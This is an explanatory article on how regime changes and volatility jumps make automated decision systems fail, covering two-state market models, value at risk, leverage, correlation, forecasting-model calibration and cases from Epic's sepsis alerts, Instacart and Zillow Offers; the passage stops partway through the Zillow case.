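# Regime changes and volatility jumps as causes of failure in automated decision systems

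## What regimes, volatility and exposure are

An automated decision system is software that turns a model's outputs into actions without a person approving each one. Such systems trade shares, change shop prices, grant or refuse loans, and page nurses about particular hospital patients. In each case, developers first fit a model to past data, which means choosing its internal numbers so that its outputs match those data as closely as possible. When they put the model to use, they assume that the future will resemble those data.

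That assumption can hold for years and then fail within days. A regime is a period in which the process that generates the data keeps roughly the same statistical properties, and a regime change is an abrupt move between regimes. Ang and Timmermann (2011), in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, give the 2008–2009 crisis as an example. The average return on shares, the size of their daily swings and the degree to which they moved together all changed sharply at the start of the crisis and stayed changed throughout. Much of the research on the subject concerns markets because they produce prices every day and losses there are easy to count.

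### Volatility, exposure and leverage

A return is the percentage change in a price over a period, here a day. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of the ratio of the two prices, which is nearly the same for small moves. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. If a share's returns follow a bell curve and its daily volatility is 1%, its return will be within one percentage point of its average on about two days in three. Volatility expansion is a rapid rise in volatility, often a doubling or more within days. The same idea applies to anything that varies around an average, such as a ward's daily admissions or a shop's weekly sales.

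Nobody observes volatility directly. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025) describes the basic estimate, which is calculated from the spread of a run of recent returns on the assumption that the true volatility stayed constant over the run. If volatility is 1% for ten days and 2% for the next ten, the estimate over all twenty days is about 1.6%, which was not the true volatility on any of them.

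Exposure is how much someone gains or loses for a given move in the outcome. A fund that holds $100 million of shares loses $1 million when they fall by 1%. Outside markets, exposure depends mostly on volume, so a bank whose software approves 1,000 loans a month has about ten times the exposure of one whose software approves 100 loans of the same size. Leverage is exposure divided by the capital that backs it. If the fund put up $20 million of its own money and borrowed the rest, its leverage is 5, and the same 1% fall costs it 5% of its capital. When daily volatility rises from 1% to 2%, the standard deviation of the fund's daily result rises from 5% of capital to 10%, even though its holdings haven't changed.

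### How data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Its three kinds can all be illustrated with an imaginary triage program that uses a patient's age, temperature and cough to estimate whether the patient has influenza.

Suppose the hospital starts to serve a large retirement home. Its patients are now older, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have influenza as before. Only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. Now suppose winter comes and one patient in five has influenza instead of one in fifty, while the illness looks the same in those who have it. The frequency of the outcome has changed, which is called label shift. Finally, suppose a new strain arrives that upsets the stomach and rarely causes a cough. The relation between input and outcome has changed,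 so a cough no longer predicts influenza as it did in the old data. This is called concept shift or concept drift.

Real events usually combine more than one kind of change. A jump in market volatility widens the range of outcomes that can follow from the same inputs, which changes the relation between inputs and outcomes even if the average outcome stays the same. Many trading models take the size of recent price moves as an input, so their inputs change too.

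A regime change differs from gradual drift in its speed. If volatility drifts from 1% to 2% over two years of trading, it rises by about 0.002 percentage points a day, and no single week looks odd. In a regime change, the same rise happens overnight. The change also has to last, which is how Ang and Timmermann distinguish it from a jump, which is over by the next period. They report that the standard models of the 1980s, in which volatility adjusts a little after each day's return, sometimes moved too gradually to match the sudden changes in the data, and that researchers in the 1990s added regimes to them for that reason. The boundary between regime changes and drift is not sharp, because a model with very many regimes, each close to its neighbour, behaves much like one with slow drift.

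### Volatility clustering

Large price moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction, and small moves tend to follow small ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) lists it among the regularities common to a wide variety of markets and instruments.

Safari and colleagues tested the list on bonds, commodities, currencies and share indices, using monthly series that go back to 1871, and on minute-by-minute prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum. They measured how strongly each return correlates with earlier returns. In the traditional markets, though not in the two cryptocurrencies, the correlation soon became indistinguishable from zero, so today's rise is almost no help in guessing whether prices will rise tomorrow. When they ignored direction and compared only the sizes of the moves, they found a correlation that faded slowly. On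 the curve they fitted to daily data, one has to look nearly five times as far back for it to halve. Volatility can be forecast because the size of moves persists in this way, even though their direction is close to unpredictable in these markets.

The same paper also reports evidence of intermittency, defined there as continual switching between periods of high and low volatility. This result is less certain than the one on correlations because no standard test for intermittency exists and the authors had to choose their own benchmark processes for comparison.

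### The two-state model

The simplest description of such switching comes from *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989). It models the growth of US output after the Second World War as a process that moves between two states, one with positive average growth and one with negative. The moves follow a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the present state. Economists can't observe the state directly, so they infer the probability of each state from the output figures.

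In markets the states differ mainly in volatility. Ang and Timmermann fitted a two-state model to monthly returns on US shares from 1953 to 2010. They could reject the hypothesis that the states had equal volatility, but not that they had equal average returns. The same description fits other fields. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies a calm state and a crisis state to machine learning in general, and mentions clinical risk models and software that detects network intrusions.

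Take a market with the following numbers, and call it the example market. Its average return is zero in both states.

| | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of leaving the state, per day | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Average length of a spell | 500 trading days (two years) | 50 trading days (ten weeks) |
| Share of days in the long run | about 91% | about 9% |

The two lower rows follow from the daily chances of leaving each state. The average spell is one divided by that chance, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Over a long period, the market must enter turbulence as often as it leaves it, so 0.002 times the calm share equals 0.02 times the turbulent share, and there are ten calm days for each turbulent one. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) gives the general formula for a state's long-run share, which is the chance of leaving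 the other state divided by the sum of the two chances. For turbulence that is 0.002 / 0.022, or one day in eleven.

Clustering follows from this without further assumptions. If returns follow the bell curve within each state, a move of more than 3% happens about once in 370 calm days and about once in seven or eight turbulent ones. Over the long run, about five-sixths of these big moves fall in turbulent spells, which make up only an eleventh of all days. The correlation between one day's return and the next day's is exactly zero, but the correlation between their squares is about 0.13, by a formula from Ang and Timmermann.

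Now suppose a developer fits a model to 500 days of this market, starting on a calm day. The window contains no turbulent days only if the market stays calm 499 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.998 to the power 499, or about 37%. With a 1,000-day window the probability is still about 14%, and it takes roughly 1,500 days, or six years, to bring it down to 5%.

Windows that start in calm hold about 41 turbulent days on average, or 8%, which is close to the true long-run share. This average is misleading because more than a third of these windows hold none, and the rest hold about 65 on average. In this model, a long calm also doesn't make turbulence more imminent. After 500 calm days, the expected wait is another 500. Using 25 years of global stock indices, Poudel tried to predict the loss caused by a difference in the share of crisis days between training and use. Estimates from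 the training data alone showed no significant correlation with what followed.

The example market is simplified, but its numbers are plausible. Ang and Timmermann estimate that, from 1975 to 2010, the monthly volatility of the dollar against the German mark and later the euro was 4.3% in one state and 2.5% in the other. The estimated switching probabilities imply that the volatile state takes up about 13% of months. US shares fit the example less well. Their volatile state is again about twice as volatile as the calm one (4.9% against 2.4% a month), but it is also more persistent than the calm state and would take up about two-thirds of months. The example's 9% therefore does not apply to markets in general.

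### Where the two-state picture misleads

Every day in the example market has a true regime label, but real days come without labels, and real markets may not have distinct regimes at all. Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, describes a sceptical view of recessions, in which the economy suffers good and bad shocks all the time, a recession is a run of unusually bad ones, and the line between recession and expansion is an arbitrary way to summarise the data. Hamilton himself thinks that different forces take over past some tipping point, as when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to reinforce each other.

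The evidence offered for this is that a two-state model fitted to output figures alone gives nearly the same growth rates and probabilities of switching between states as those calculated from the official recession dates. This is a good result, but it shows that the two methods pick out much the same quarters, not that the economy really has two states. It also concerns recessions rather than volatility.

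Anyone who accepts that there are regimes must still decide how many. The usual statistical tests are not valid for this question, because if there is only one regime, the parameters of the second have no true values to estimate. Ang and Timmermann say that researchers often just fix the number at two. Others have used ten, or even thousands with tight restrictions on how the regimes relate. In real markets, the correlation between the squares of two days' returns fades slowly as the days get further apart, which hints that two regimes are too few. In the two-regime example market, this correlation halves with about every 31 extra days between the returns and is almost gone after a year, whereas on the curve that Safari and colleagues fitted, each halving takes longer than the one before.

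The switching chances are also much less certain than they look in a table, because their precision depends on the number of switches observed, and even decades of data may contain only a handful. Ang and Timmermann's estimate for the dollar implies that a volatile spell lasts about eight months on average, but one standard error either way gives a range of four months to nearly three years. Some models also let the chances vary with the age of the spell or with a leading economic indicator.

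The most serious doubt is whether regimes come back. Turbulence always returns in the example market, and always with a volatility of 2%, so a developer who waits long enough will collect data on it. In 1998 the statistician Siddhartha Chib proposed a different model, in which the process never returns to an earlier regime. Ang and Timmermann think his model suits changes in technology and some changes in law or politics, while recurring regimes suit booms and recessions or calm and turbulent markets. A mixture of the two is possible. Hamilton leans towards recurrence because crises end and a government that has changed its policy once can change it back.

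If regimes do not recur, even a fifty-year sample may include no data from the next regime. Hamilton points out that it is then unclear how to forecast beyond the sample. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) propose treating past breaks as draws from a common distribution and using their size and spacing as a guide to future breaks.

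## Why a model fitted to calm conditions fails when they end

Suppose a developer fits a trading system to 500 days of the example market and none of those days is turbulent, which is true of more than a third of such windows. If turbulence begins after launch, the system can lose money through five mechanisms: the wrong mix of regimes, the wrong scale, leverage, correlation and extrapolation. Leverage and correlation can cause losses even if the system predicts the direction of prices as well as before.

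### The wrong mix of regimes

Many models are less accurate in turbulence than in calm, so their average error depends on how many days of each kind the data contain. A model might get 10% of its predictions wrong on calm days and 35% on turbulent ones. If 2% of days are turbulent, as in its training data, its average error is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 35%, or 10.5%. If 40% of days are turbulent once the model is in use, its average error is 20%. The average almost doubles even though the error rate on each kind of day stays the same.

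Poudel writes the general rule as an identity:

gap in error = (turbulent share in use − turbulent share in training) × (turbulent error − calm error)

In the example, 0.38 times 25 percentage points gives a gap of 9.5 points. Only the errors depend on the model, not the shares of calm and turbulent days, so a developer can close the gap by building a model that does equally well in both regimes. Such a model is usually less accurate in calm conditions. A model with an error of 15% in both regimes has no gap, but its overall error is higher than the original model's when fewer than a fifth of days are turbulent.

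The identity is arithmetic about averages, and using it to predict a failure requires assuming that the error within each regime stays the same. If the next turbulent spell differs in kind from the last, the figure of 35% no longer applies, and a developer whose data contain no turbulence cannot calculate such a figure. A low average error can also hide the problem before launch. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) cites a study of traffic forecasts in which the average error was 3 miles per hour, but errors at transitions between traffic conditions were nearly 11.

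Poudel tested five types of model that predicted whether each of ten stock indices would rise or fall the next day. The models trained on eight years of data and were tested on the next two, which gave 84 pairs of periods. For each pair, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. The rank correlation between this penalty and the gap in error was 0.729, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. But this calculation used the crisis share of the later two years, which nobody knows at launch. When Poudel estimated the penalty from training data alone, the correlation was only 0.084.

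The figure of 0.729 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty and the gap share a factor, and quantities that share a factor tend to correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The classifier separated the regimes about equally well in every period, so the penalty was little more than the change in the crisis share. The gap included the same change as a factor because Poudel calculated it by reweighting the later period's errors, not by comparing them with errors in the training years. The 84 pairs are also not independent, because the ten indices went through many of the same crises. The failure of the advance estimate doesn't depend on a shared factor, and it is more useful to a developer.

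### The wrong scale

Banks and funds often express risk as value at risk (VaR), the loss they should exceed only with a stated small probability. If daily returns follow a bell curve, 1% of them fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. In the calm state of the example market, the 1% VaR of a fund that holds the market without leverage is therefore 2.33% of its value. A day with a larger loss is called a VaR exception, and there should be about one in every 100 days.

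If volatility doubles and the VaR stays at 2.33%, the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average. Exceptions then occur on about 12% of days, or one day in eight. The increase is larger when the VaR is set for rarer losses. Exceptions to a 5% VaR become about four times as frequent, and exceptions to a 0.1% VaR about sixty times as frequent. The average exception also exceeds the 1% VaR by more, about one percentage point in turbulent conditions compared with a third of a point in calm ones.

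This calculation assumes that returns follow the bell curve and that nobody updates the VaR. Real returns include more extreme days than a bell curve would produce, which changes the figures but not the direction of the effect. Updating helps, but slowly. Suppose a bank estimates volatility from the last 250 days. After 50 days of turbulence, the average length of a turbulent spell, the estimate has risen only to about 1.26%, and the chance of an exception is still about 7% a day. A 20-day window would have caught up by then, but its estimates are always noisy.

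*Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (2026) converts five-day volatility forecasts into a one-day VaR. In high-volatility periods, losses exceeded the 1% VaR 6.2% to 7.2% of the time and the 5% VaR 11.9% to 16.9% of the time, depending on the model. If returns followed a bell curve, true volatility was about 1.4 to 1.7 times the forecast. Part of the excess may come from the choice of periods, because losses will exceed the VaR too often in periods picked in hindsight for their volatility, even with a perfect forecast.

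Some newer forecasting models are designed to avoid much of the scale problem. Amazon's Chronos-2 takes a window of recent data, subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, forecasts the standardised series and then reverses the standardisation. If every number in the window doubles, so does the forecast. Bishi and colleagues proved this for all models of this form and confirmed it on the released version of Chronos-2 by doubling a window of real data. If the later outcomes also double, the error stays the same relative to the size of the series.

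The proof assumes that the change affects the whole window. Just after a regime change, most of the window still comes from the calm period, so its standard deviation is too low for the new conditions. The error also doubles in absolute terms, and an investor's losses on an unchanged position depend on the absolute error.

### Leverage

An investment that gains 10% and then loses 10% is down 1%, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. That is a loss of about 0.5% per period, which is half the square of 10%. More generally, when results compound, a volatility of σ reduces growth by about σ²/2 per period. Leverage of L multiplies both the average return μ and the volatility by L, so capital grows at a rate of roughly

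growth = Lμ − L²σ²/2

The benefit rises in proportion to leverage, and the drag on growth rises with the square of leverage. Growth is therefore highest at a leverage of μ/σ², falls to zero at twice that level, and is negative beyond it.

The example market has an average return of zero, so borrowing to invest in it makes no sense. Suppose instead that its average return is 0.04% a day after borrowing costs, or about 10% a year.

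| Leverage | Growth per day at 1% volatility | Growth per day at 2% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.08% | −0.16% |

In calm conditions, the best leverage is 4. When volatility doubles, it falls to 1, and a fund that stays at 4 shrinks by 0.16% a day. A fund that had chosen 2, half the best leverage in calm conditions, stops growing.

Over a single turbulent spell, luck affects the fund's result more than the growth rate does. At a leverage of 4, negative growth costs the fund about 8% of its capital over 50 turbulent days, while the standard deviation of its result is about 57%. Roughly one such spell in six would leave the fund with about half its capital or less, and its lenders might force it to sell before its losses got that large. In calm conditions, roughly one 50-day period in six would lose the fund about a fifth of its capital or more.

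In this market, ignoring turbulence reduces long-run growth only slightly. Only one day in eleven is turbulent, so a fund that always keeps its leverage at 4 still grows by 0.058% a day on average. The best constant leverage for the full mix of days is about 3.1, which gives 0.063%. The main danger is that the fund may not survive a bad spell long enough to benefit from later growth.

All of this assumes that the average return stays the same when volatility rises. Ang and Timmermann could not reject equal average returns across regimes for US shares, which is consistent with that assumption but doesn't establish it, since average returns are hard to estimate. If the average return quadrupled along with the square of volatility, the best leverage would still be 4. The formula also assumes that the fund resets its leverage every day and that prices never fall very far at once. At a leverage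 of 4, a 25% fall in one day wipes out the capital. The mechanism applies only where results compound, so it has no direct counterpart in systems such as a hospital's alarm software.

### Correlation

A fund that holds many shares has a lower volatility than the typical share in it, because some rise while others fall. How much lower depends on correlation, which is 1 when two shares move exactly in step and 0 when their moves are unrelated. For N positions of equal size, each with volatility s and with the same correlation ρ between every pair,

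portfolio variance = s² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

With 50 positions and a correlation of 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.118, and the portfolio's volatility is the square root of that, or 34% of a single share's. If the correlation rises to 0.6, the portfolio's volatility rises to 78% of a single share's, about 2.3 times its earlier level, although no single position has changed. The fund's diversification falls from the equivalent of eight or nine unrelated shares to fewer than two. Buying more shares would barely help, because at that correlation the volatility cannot fall below 77% of a single share's, however many the fund holds.

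If the fund never updated the 1% VaR it set when the correlation was 0.1, that VaR would also be too low once the correlation rose to 0.6. Losses would exceed it on about 15% of days, or about 30% if the volatility of each share doubled at the same time.

The correlations of 0.1 and 0.6 are round numbers for illustration, but there is evidence for the direction of the change. Ang and Timmermann found that shares moved together much more from the start of the 2008 crisis. *RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing investments by regime, also states that correlations between assets and between industries often rise sharply in unstable markets.

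Volatility usually rises along with correlation. Suppose each share's return is the sum of a market-wide move and some noise of its own. If the correlation between shares rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while the noise stays the same, the market-wide part must have become about 3.7 times as volatile. Each share is then 1.5 times as volatile as before, and the portfolio is 3.4 times as volatile. Correlation can also rise because investors under pressure sell many holdings at once.

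The calculation assumes that all the positions profit from rising prices. If a fund instead bet on 25 shares to rise and 25 to fall, its volatility would drop by a third, because the market-wide moves cancel out.

The same calculation applies to lending. If a bank has 1,000 loans, each with a 2% chance of default, it should expect 20 defaults. If the defaults are independent, their standard deviation is about 4. With a correlation of just 0.05 between each pair of loans, it is about 32. Software that assesses each loan separately can correctly estimate every borrower's chance of default and still greatly underestimate the bank's total risk.

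### Extrapolation

Turbulence can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and models that agreed on the old data may disagree on these. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many failures to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which of these models the developer gets.

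The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. A disease with a β of 1.1 that lasts one day grows at 10% a day, and so does a disease with a β of 0.15 that lasts 20 days. Yet about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with 30% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, their forecasts matched the data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting guess for D.

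They also found the problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, all with similar accuracy on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models' accuracy varied much more on other participants. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for the British group would have done little to identify a good one for the others.

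More data from the old conditions may not solve this. Poudel proves a worst-case result for a developer with only calm data by imagining two worlds that are identical in calm conditions. In turbulence, a new situation arises in both worlds, but the right answer in one is wrong in the other. Calm data cannot show which world the developer is in, so any method must get that situation wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however many calm days it learns from. If the data include some turbulent days, the worst-case loss shrinks as the data grow.

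When an input is unfamiliar, the predicted probabilities of many models move towards certainty rather than back towards 50%. In logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the input. If the largest input in the training data gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, an input twice as large gives 81 to 1, or almost 99%, and one four times as large gives 6,561 to 1. When volatility doubles, any input that measures the size of a price move tends to double too, so the model's confidence rises where there are no data to support it. A decision tree instead gives every input beyond the edge of its training data the same answer as at the edge.

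One partial remedy is to train several models with small variations and average them. D'Amour and colleagues cite research in which such averages detected unfamiliar inputs well and lowered the confidence of predictions on them.

Extrapolation is a problem only if the new regime brings inputs outside the range of the training data, or combinations of inputs that the data never included. If turbulence just brings more of the large moves that occasionally occur in calm periods, the failure is better described as the result of training on the wrong mix of regimes.

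### Do larger, pretrained models still fail this way?

The 2020 results on underspecification mostly concern models built for a single task. Many developers now use time-series foundation models instead, such as Chronos-2. These are neural networks that learn from a huge collection of series, on subjects from weather to retail sales, and then forecast a new series without further training. This breadth might protect them, because when a jump in volatility is new to one market, a similar jump has probably happened in some other series.

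Researchers have mostly tested these models for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of outcomes should fall within a model's 90% intervals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five foundation models on six datasets, including shop sales, blood glucose and crime. On most datasets, stated probabilities and observed frequencies differed by about five percentage points or less on average. The models were better calibrated than two older methods and were not systematically overconfident.

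A later study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), is less favourable. It covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations and reports widespread miscalibration. In the worst case, the 80% intervals from the model Sundial contained only 40% of outcomes. On Seattle traffic data, the 90% intervals from Chronos-2 contained 77% of outcomes.

The two studies disagree less than it appears from these figures. Adler and colleagues pooled all the forecasts, so intervals that were too narrow in some places could offset intervals that were too wide in others. On the same pooled measure, several of the 14 models in the later study also had errors of about five points. When the error was calculated separately for each step into the future, it was 40% higher on average. Errors also cancelled between high and low forecasts. In one model's forecasts of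 air pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below a level that only 10% should have fallen below. Risk managers care most about such extremes, and a good pooled score is weak evidence that a model predicts them well.

Model size made little difference. In the Moirai family, the average calibration error across forecast steps fell from 8.6 points in the small version to 7.8 in the large one. For Chronos-T5, an older relative of Chronos-2, it went from 12.5 to 12.4 between the two sizes tested. A simple correction helped more. It reduced the pooled error by 67% when fitted to forecasts drawn at random from the whole period, but by only 37% when fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts and applied to later ones. This suggests that the errors change over time, so a correction learned in one period only partly suits the next.

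Neither study looked specifically at regime changes. Bishi and colleagues came closer when they ran Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM on three traffic datasets and compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter hours, and one set of road sensors with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better after the shift. The worst result was on weekend traffic in one dataset, where the error rose by up to 29%, even though this was the mildest of the three shifts in that dataset by standard statistical measures.

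They attribute this to the models standardising their inputs. The usual distance measures mostly reflect changes in level and scale, which standardisation removes. Changes in pattern affect these measures less but can do more harm. In the dataset with the weekend failure, each forecast used a little over five days of readings, so a forecast at noon on Saturday used nothing from before Monday. The lack of an earlier weekend in the window may have contributed to the failure. A rule that used the day and time had a lower error than either model. Because standardisation removes changes in scale, a jump in market volatility that leaves other patterns intact might do these models little harm once it fills the window, but weekend traffic is weak evidence about financial crises.

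No forecaster can avoid all the damage from an abrupt change. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, on artificial sequences in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once. The error jumped to almost ten times its usual level at the change and took several observations to recover. Even so, the networks performed about as well as the best possible statistical method that doesn't know the date of the change. Supplying the date in advance removed most of the jump. The researchers also gave the dates of policy changes to a pretrained model that forecast infectious diseases in Thailand, which cut the error by about 25% for the forecasts most affected. This is useful for scheduled events such as central bank meetings, but the dates of most market crises aren't known in advance.

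Even simple extrapolation is unreliable. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the forecasting models Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on steady trends and repeating cycles, which should be easy to forecast almost perfectly. The forecasts were often poor. Further training of Chronos-2 improved its results on some patterns and worsened them on others.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026), the closest test to the subject of market turbulence, compares nine foundation models with eight conventional ones on 50 shares, currencies and futures. Six of the nine did not beat a simple regression on past daily, weekly and monthly volatility at any forecast horizon. Only the smallest foundation model beat it at every horizon, and the margin was narrow. Several of the foundation models forecast lower volatility than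 the regression did and scored worse on a measure that penalises underestimates. Underestimating volatility makes a VaR too small.

*Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) reports that language models' volatility forecasts also had larger errors in turbulent periods, and that including examples from the matching regime in the prompt reduced those errors. This requires data from such a regime.

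After a crisis, the error can change direction, so that a model overstates uncertainty. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that economic forecasts made after the Covid shock were biased and that their intervals stayed too wide. When turbulence ends, the bank with the 250-day window also still estimates volatility at 1.26%, although the true figure is back to 1%.

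A pretrained model may do well on a past crisis because its training data included that crisis, which would not help it with the next one. Bishi and colleagues report that public training collections contain exact copies of some standard test datasets.

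## Documented failures in hospitals, shops, housing and banks

Companies rarely publish their models' errors, and they have even less reason to announce that a model kept working. The public record outside trading is therefore short and consists mostly of failures. The best-documented failures date from 2020 and 2021, when the Covid pandemic changed the data in many fields within weeks. These cases help explain how models fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

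### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early. The model gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. It was already in use in 2019, so its training data contained no Covid patients.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts before and after Covid arrived. They used the same alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the week of the first Covid case. The figures below are daily averages for all 24 hospitals combined.

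| Week | Patients | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and, on average, sicker patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

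Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the pandemic made it worse. More than a quarter of Covid patients in hospital during the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who really were deteriorating. Even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short, and hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit a viral illness. The clearest explanation in the data for the extra alerts is a change in the mix of patients. The relation between symptoms and sepsis may also have changed, but alert counts can't show whether it did.

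The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, when nurses reported that there were too many. The hospitals would not have noticed the problem much sooner by counting alerts alone. One week after the first case, there were 911 alerts a day, within the earlier range of 863 to 983. The share of patients with an alert had already risen to 11%, from 9% or 10% in every earlier week, but this was only a slightly earlier and weak sign.

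The same software also behaved differently across hospitals facing the same disease. The share generally rose at the larger ones, while the smaller ones varied more.

### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart is a grocery delivery company whose workers, called shoppers, collect orders from ordinary shops. It doesn't control the shops' stock, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a product in a particular shop. The software then hides items that shoppers are unlikely to find, labels them as out of stock or suggests that the customer choose a replacement. Instacart trained the model on shoppers' reports of whether they had found each item. According to VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems to handle a 500% jump*, the inputs also included the time, the day of the week and details of the product.

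In March 2020 customers began to stockpile toilet paper, flour and hand sanitiser, and shops limited how many each person could buy. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a metric for Instacart's model fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers to the problem.

These figures may show the percentage of ordered items that were on the shelf, rather than the percentage of predictions that were correct. Vanian describes the metric as one used to evaluate how many items shoppers find in a store. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* supports this reading, since it reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. If that is the same measure, empty shelves caused part of the fall, which would have been large even with a good model.

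The model was still partly at fault. If the model had detected the shortages immediately, the software could have hidden the missing products, and shoppers would have found most of what customers could still order. Instacart later said that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened because the model could not keep up with the changes. The company didn't give the size of that gap, so the model's own error in March 2020 remains unknown.

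The model failed because the relation between its inputs and the outcome changed. A product that had nearly always been in stock on a Tuesday morning no longer was. The model used data from the previous 30 days, which went out of date as a bank's 250-day estimate of volatility does. Suppose shoppers used to find toilet paper 95% of the time, and that drops overnight to 40%. If the number of orders is the same each day, the 30-day average is still 77% ten days later, while a seven-day average has fallen to 40%.

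Instacart cut the window to a week, and in some cases to three days, and began running the model every hour. Vanian gives the new window as up to ten days. Sharath Rao, the company's director of machine learning, described the choice to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, still short of its old level. By then shopping patterns had changed again, as protests over the killing of George Floyd affected which stores were open and how well stocked they were.

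Instacart later began adjusting the probability below which its software hides an item. Staff can change this threshold immediately, whereas a model needs many new observations before its estimates change. The company now sets thresholds separately by retailer, location and type of product. Higher thresholds prevent more orders for missing products but hide more products that are on the shelf. Order cancellations due to missing items also spiked in later, smaller crises, including floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

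### Zillow's house purchases

From 2018 to 2021, the property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. According to investors who later sued the company, an algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers at first, so the system was only partly automated. Fortune (2021) quotes the chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the business depended on accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead.

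On its third-quarter results call, Zillow (2021) said it had tested this idea on historical data and in simulations. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold, but it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. At the third quarter's average sale price of about $387,000, the target allowed a gain or loss of about $7,700 per home, and the expected loss was roughly $19,000 to $27,000.

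Zillow's second-quarter result was already almost three times the limit. Barton said on the call that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions at different times. An unexpectedly large profit is as much a forecast error as an unexpected loss, but it gives managers little reason to stop buying, and Zillow went on to buy more homes.

Bloomberg's *Zillow's Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble* reports that Zillow changed its algorithms to make higher offers during the fastest rise in US house prices on record. It won so many bids that it had to stop making offers, and then price growth slowed. Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter (Michigan Public, 2021).

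#### Forecast error and scale

Accounts of why Zillow Offers closed usually repeat the company's own explanation. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, for example, gives unpredictable home prices as the main reason. Unpredictable prices explain why Zillow lost money on a typical house, but not why it owned so many houses.

Zillow's accounts can be used to roughly separate the effect of its forecast error from that of its decision to expand. Its balance sheet shows that its stock of homes grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3,758 million nine months later, while borrowing under its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2,674 million. For the third quarter, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. The write-down was about 7.5% of the stock's book value before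 the write-down. The same percentage of the stock at the end of 2020 would have been about $37 million, so expanding made the loss from the forecast error about eight times larger. This estimate is rough because a company that was buying more slowly might also have bid less for each house.

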